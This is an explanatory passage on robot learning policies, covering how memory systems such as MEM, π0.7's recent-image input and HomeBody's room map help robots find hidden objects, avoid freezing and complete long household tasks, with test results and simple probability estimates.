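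Robots do better at simpler jobs. The robot maker Humanoid reports that its robot moved 60 containers an hour in Siemens's logistics operations, ran for more than eight hours, and picked up and placed containers successfully in over 90% of attempts. At that pace, a 90% success rate would still mean a failure every ten minutes on average, and someone has to be there to deal with it.

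## Hidden objects, memory and long tasks

Some of the packing failures at the Siemens plant involved a cable under a manual, which the cameras could not pick out. Much more is hidden in homes, where the milk is behind the fridge door, the scissors are in one of several drawers, and an image of the sink doesn't show whether the robot has already put soap on the sponge. These are cases of partial observability, meaning that the current camera images do not contain everything needed to choose the next action. This is a problem for policies such as π0 and π0.5, which compute each action chunk from the current images alone.

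### One image, several right answers

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes a test in which a person puts an object into one of four drawers and closes it, and the robot then has to fetch the object. Once the drawer is shut, the images look the same whichever drawer holds the object. A policy without memory that imitates well copies the mixture of choices in its recordings, so if the four drawers are equally likely, it opens each one a quarter of the time. More demonstrations don't help, because they all contain the same ambiguous image. Without memory, π0.6 succeeded 25% of the time, the same as chance. In another test, it had to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder, and it guessed whether to add another scoop, succeeding 50% of the time.

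Hidden objects are harder to find in an unfamiliar home. If every recording from one kitchen shows the mugs coming out of the left-hand cupboard, a policy can learn to always go left, which works in that kitchen but can fail in another. Data from many homes can teach a policy sensible guesses, such as looking for milk in the fridge. It can't show where a particular household keeps its medicine, so the robot has to search or be told.

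Searching also goes faster with memory. A robot that opens one of four drawers at random, closes it and keeps no record of it will open four drawers on average before it finds the object. One that never repeats a drawer will open 2.5. With 20 cupboards and drawers, the averages are 20 and 10.5. (Leaving the drawers open would help a robot without memory, since the open drawers would show up in the images.)

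### Covered cameras and a hidden pineapple

The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which tested π0-FAST-DROID in its kitchen, also tested it with parts of the scene hidden. In the first test, the robot had to pick up a pink object and put it in a bowl with one or both cameras covered. The lab ran four trials of each condition, with up to 300 commands per trial, or about 20 seconds at DROID's usual rate.

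| What the team covered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The side camera, partway through | 50% |
| The wrist camera, throughout | 0% |
| Both cameras at first, then neither | 75% |

When the wrist camera was covered, the robot froze and did not recover. The policy probably relies on this camera for grasping, because it gives the closest view of the gap between the gripper and the object. But the robot may have frozen only because a black wrist image is unlike anything in ordinary recordings.

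With only four trials, the 95% Wilson interval is 51–100% for four successes and 0–49% for none, so the wrist camera clearly matters, but the success rates for the two middle results are very uncertain. The last row shows one advantage of having no memory. The arm moved chaotically while both cameras were covered, but once they were uncovered the policy could start afresh from a normal image.

In the second test, the robot had to pick up a hidden toy pineapple, with 12 trials for each hiding place. It succeeded in 67% of trials when the pineapple was in one of three boxes on the table, 25% when it was in a drawer, and 0% when it was under a cloth. The confidence intervals for the boxes (39–86%) and the cloth (0–24%) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two success rates.

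The drawer result partly reflects a handling problem, because the arm kept hitting the drawer. The cloth tests search more directly, because no camera position would have shown the pineapple. The robot had to lift the cloth to see what was under it, and it never managed to. The team found that the policy explores inefficiently and only in certain parts of the scene. DROID's collectors typed in tasks that seemed possible in the scene in front of them, so they probably recorded few searches for things they couldn't see. Twenty seconds is also a short time to search.

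### Why the robot froze at the drawer handle

When the team typed "Open the drawer", the robot sometimes reached for the handle, closed its gripper on it and stopped. It lacked information about how long it had already been holding the handle, although nothing was hidden from the cameras this time.

GRASP Lab's explanation is that most training frames of a gripper on a handle show no movement, probably because people pause after grasping. The policy picks the most common action for each image, which here is to stay still. This leaves the image unchanged, so the policy picks the same action again, and the robot can stay stuck until somebody intervenes.

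Physical Intelligence suggested adding some randomness to the choice. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, sampling with temperature $T$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely option. At $T=1$, it uses its own probabilities. If it gives 80% to staying still and 20% to pulling, it will start pulling in one prediction out of five on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after ten predictions is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. This is a simplification, because the real policy chooses a movement token by token. Randomness can also produce a worse movement when the most likely one was right.

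Idle frames in the training data are a plausible but incomplete explanation for the freezes. Pertsch and colleagues had cut idle moments out of DROID before training this policy, so if idle frames are to blame, some must have survived the cut. GRASP Lab suggests two other causes. The small language model inside π0 may fail to interpret an instruction, or it may output tokens that don't decode into a valid movement, in which case the software commands no movement. The second fault usually disappears at the next prediction, so it can't explain a long freeze.

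A policy that receives a few seconds of past images could tell a gripper that has just closed from one that has been waiting. But past images can also hurt performance, because the next movement in most recordings is much like the last one, and the policy can do well in training by continuing whatever it was doing. A robot that has stood still for three seconds would then keep standing still. Researchers call this causal confusion, and several earlier attempts to add memory made policies worse.

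### Recent images and written notes

Torne and colleagues added memory to π0.6 with a system called MEM (Multi-Scale Embodied Memory). It stores the last few seconds as images and everything older as text. Like π0.5, the policy first chooses a subtask and then computes movements for it. MEM changes what each of the two parts receives:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}, \hat{\ell}, m' \mid \text{history}, m, \ell) \approx \pi_{\text{low}}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}_{\text{recent}}, \hat{\ell}, \ell)\;\pi_{\text{high}}(\hat{\ell}, m' \mid \mathbf{o}_{\text{now}}, m, \ell)$$

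The high-level part, $\pi_{\text{high}}$, takes the current images, the overall instruction $\ell$ and the notes so far, $m$, and outputs the next subtask $\hat{\ell}$ and updated notes $m'$. The low-level part, $\pi_{\text{low}}$, takes the recent images, the subtask and the instruction, and outputs an action chunk $\mathbf{a}$. The equation is approximate because it assumes that the recent images and notes together contain all the relevant history.

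Images are expensive to process, and feeding the model several sets of them one by one soon makes it too slow to control a robot. MEM compresses them in three steps:

1. The vision network divides every image into small patches, as it would for a single image.
2. In most layers, it compares patches only within the same image. In every fourth layer, it also compares each patch with the patch at the same position in earlier images.
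3. In its upper layers, it drops the patches of the earlier images. Only the patches of the current image go on to the language model, and they now carry information from the earlier ones.

Comparing every patch with every other patch in $K$ images of $n$ patches takes about $n^2K^2$ comparisons. Comparing patches separately within each image and across time takes about $Kn^2 + nK^2$. For six images of 1,000 patches each, this reduces the number of comparisons from 36 million to about 6 million. The language model receives no more tokens than it would from a single moment. The design adds no new weights, and with one image it gives the same output as the original network, so it keeps what that network learned from web images.

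In pre-training, the model received six sets of images one second apart, reaching five seconds back. In fine-tuning, it received up to 18 sets covering 54 seconds. Neither window is long enough to show that the robot opened a drawer two minutes ago. Keeping one image a second from four cameras for 15 minutes would mean processing 3,600 images, so older events have to be stored in another form.

The memory is a short summary in words. After putting away a plate and picking up a bowl, the model might note that the plate is in the cabinet and that it has picked up a bowl. To create training examples, the team took recordings that people had already divided into subtasks, marked each subtask as a success or failure, and had a language model summarise whatever still mattered for the rest of the job. They told it to drop needless detail. For example, it can leave out the colours of three bowls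 as long as it records which cabinet they are in.

This compression also makes the notes more reliable. Torne and colleagues tried a simpler version that listed every past subtask, and it did significantly worse. Human demonstrators usually pick up a bowl on the first try, so "pick up bowl" appears once in the training lists. A robot that fails three times and tries again lists that subtask four times, unlike the lists it trained on. MEM avoids this because its notes don't change until the robot has the bowl.

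But a model that keeps notes has to choose what to write down before it is clear what information it will need. If the robot opens a drawer to look for a spoon and the model doesn't note the batteries inside, its notes won't help the robot find batteries when somebody asks for them ten minutes later.

### Recipes in unseen kitchens

The test most relevant to new places was setting out the ingredients and cookware for a recipe. The team trained on 42 recipes in a variety of kitchens, then tested five of them in unseen kitchens with new objects, running ten trials per policy for each recipe. The robot got a point for each item it put in the right place, usually six or seven in all. It also had to remember to close the fridge and the cupboards. In a second test, it had to clean a kitchen, with about eight jobs such as wiping the counter, washing plates and putting food in the fridge.

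π0.6 struggled with both tasks without memory and did much better with MEM. Removing either kind of memory hurt. Without the recent images, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and go on indefinitely. Without the notes, it lost track of which items it had already fetched and which doors it had opened.

These results show that memory helps a robot keep track of its progress through a task lasting up to 15 minutes, even in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the instructions for the recipe test gave the location of every item. For mashed potatoes, the robot was told that the potatoes, butter and milk were in the fridge and the masher was in the top drawer to the left of the sink. The robot had to remember and follow these directions, which is easier than finding the items without them.

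The team also compared MEM with two kinds of memory that need less computation. One averaged all the past images into a single token, and did badly when the robot had to recall where several mugs had stood or how many items were left in a grocery bag. The other kept only the robot's own past joint positions, from which the robot can't tell which drawer a person hid something in. Only MEM did well on all the memory tests.

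The policy used the recent images noticeably less well when the team added them only in fine-tuning. Memory appears to need varied pre-training, just as coping with new rooms does. Torne and colleagues attribute the lack of causal confusion to the variety of their data, which included recordings of different speeds and quality as well as internet video. The policy with memory also matched π0.6 on tasks that don't require memory, such as folding laundry and building boxes.

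### Trying something different after a failure

Remembering a failure can also help a robot change its approach. Physical Intelligence showed this with a fridge whose door doesn't visibly indicate which side opens. Without memory, the robot kept pulling at the wrong side, but with memory it tried one side and then the other. In another test, the robot had to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in the training recordings for that task, and it tended to miss in the same way each time.

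To teach this, people took over when the robot failed and demonstrated a correction. The team fine-tuned policies with and without memory on these corrections. The policy with memory also received recent images that included the failed attempt, so it could learn what to do after a particular kind of failure, while the policy without memory saw only the correction.

According to *[Paper Notes] MEM* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper, memory raised success by about 62% on the fridge task and 11% on the chopstick task. With around ten trials per policy, the chopstick gain could easily be chance. A larger gain on the fridge task still makes sense, because an image of the table gives some information about its height, but no image shows which way the fridge opens, so the robot can only find out by pulling.

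A fridge trial counted as a success if the robot opened the door within four grasps. A robot that chose a side at random each time would succeed about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4$), provided every grasp led to a proper pull, so the trial is a weak test of whether a robot deliberately switches sides after a failed grasp. The policy without memory did badly because it didn't vary its attempts. A new home has many unfamiliar latches and hinges, so adjusting after a failed attempt may be more useful there than remembering a long list of completed chores.

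### How much π0.7's memory scores show

π0.7 uses MEM's method for recent images, with up to six sets one second apart. Ai and colleagues compared it with versions of π0.6 that had MEM and further training on each memory task. The tasks were finding the object in a drawer, scooping coffee, wiping a window, and putting three mugs under a coffee machine one after another. π0.7 did as well or better on all four without fine-tuning.

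This is less impressive as evidence of memory because Ai and colleagues measured task progress, and most of the points are for handling objects. In the drawer task, only one of the four points depends on opening the right drawer first. A robot that picked its first drawer at random, eventually found the object and made no other mistakes would score 81% on average. The mug task is a better test. Each mug goes back on the table after its turn, so two of the four points depend on picking a mug that hasn't yet been under the machine. A robot that chose at random among the three mugs would get both picks right only 22% of the time ($2/3 \times 1/3$).

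Torne and colleagues had used a stricter rule for the drawer task, under which a trial failed if the robot opened any wrong drawer. That rule would give a better idea of how much π0.7 remembers. The π0.7 result is still useful because it shows that one general model can do these tasks about as well as specialist models.

### Fifteen steps in a row

Even a robot with perfect memory has trouble with long tasks, because it has more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the errors are independent and the robot never corrects one, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For 15 steps at 95% each, this is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. To finish 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step 99.3% of the time. Figure's all-or-nothing scores for tidying toys were low for the same reason.

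Retries change the picture a great deal. If the robot notices a failure and tries again with the same chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts do:

| After a failed step | Chance of completing all 15 steps |
|---|---|
| The robot never retries | 46% |
| It notices half of its failures and retries those once | 67% |
| It notices every failure and retries once | 96% |

So a robot that is good at noticing and fixing its mistakes can be more useful than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes, though each retry takes time.

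The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. A policy that repeats the same bad grasp gains nothing from retrying, and its chance of finishing stays near 46%. Memory of the failed attempt helps the policy avoid repeating it. Retrying also can't fix some mistakes, such as dropping an egg.

The independence assumption can also make the formula's prediction too low. If failures cluster in a few difficult homes, the robot will finish more often overall than predicted, because it completes many runs without failure in the other homes. An average of 46% could therefore describe a robot that usually works in half the homes and hardly ever in the rest.

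### Talking π0.7 through an air fryer

A robot can also fail at a long task because it doesn't know what the steps are. π0.7 did only part of the job when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues tested whether it could do better if a person supplied the steps, for this and two other appliance tasks:

| Task | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Loading an air fryer | Opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in, closing it |
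| Unloading an air fryer | Removing eight toy fries, putting them all on a plate |
| Toasting a bagel | Seven steps, including turning the oven's knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard |

The robot data contained no recordings of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in human videos and outside datasets. The tasks took up to five minutes, and the rooms were new to the model. A person watched and gave one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato".

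With this coaching, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, which made very little progress because they often couldn't follow the individual instructions. Subgoal images helped π0.7 further. The coach supplied no movements, so π0.7 must already have been able to produce most of them but lacked the plan. In the π0.5 tests, the robot did no better when a person chose its steps, but those tests used familiar chores that the model could plan for itself.

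Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to fine-tune a copy of π0.7 as a planner, without recording any new teleoperated movements. The planner receives the images, the task and the list of past subtasks, and outputs the next subtask. On five tasks, including the three with appliances, the robot working alone roughly matched its performance with live coaching.

Teaching a robot a new chore this way takes little effort. But unlike the coached runs, the autonomous runs were not zero-shot, because the planner had trained on the same tasks. If the autonomous runs took place in the same rooms as the coaching, the planner had also trained on data from the test location. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an owner could teach a robot to use a new appliance in their own kitchen, but it doesn't show that the planner would work with a different air fryer in another home.

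The result also depends on how well people explain the task. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that the success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining its explanation. The owner of a new robot might not find the right wording so quickly. Sergey Levine, one of π0.7's developers, said in the same article that people can't simply tell the model to make toast.

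### HomeBody's map of the kitchen

Another approach is to leave the planning to a general vision-language model. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, connects OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Astra calls ready-made skills, rather than a VLA, for walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of an open drawer.

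The robot first explores the kitchen, recording video, depth images and laser scans while Astra chooses where it goes. Astra uses these recordings to build a 3D copy of the room in a simulator, and the system stores selected images, called keyframes. When a person later gives an instruction, Astra can refer to objects and places that are out of view. Each skill returns whether it succeeded, so Astra can change its plan after a failure, and the skills also include some retries.

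In one demonstration, a person asked for their medicine, which was out of sight. The system used its stored images to identify the correct drawer. The robot walked there, opened it with its right hand, handed over the medicine and threw away a carton that had gone off. In another, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and discarded old milk and juice cartons, which took several trips across the room.

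HomeBody's memory covers a whole room and lasts from one task to the next, while MEM's starts again with each task. A lasting memory suits a home, where the robot needs the same cupboards every day. But if somebody moves the medicine after the robot has explored the room, the robot will rely on an outdated image and go to the wrong drawer.

The kitchen was new in that Huh and colleagues collected no training data there and trained no policy for it. However, the robot had toured the room before its first task, which none of the zero-shot tests of π0.5 or Helix 2.5 allowed. A tour is reasonable for a household robot and takes much less effort than recording demonstrations, but it makes the tests hard to compare.

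The other main difference is that HomeBody can only combine the skills in its small library, while π0.7 can attempt to spin a desk fan or press a plunger even though nobody programmed a skill for it. The evidence for HomeBody is also much weaker, since it consists of demonstrations without success rates. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.
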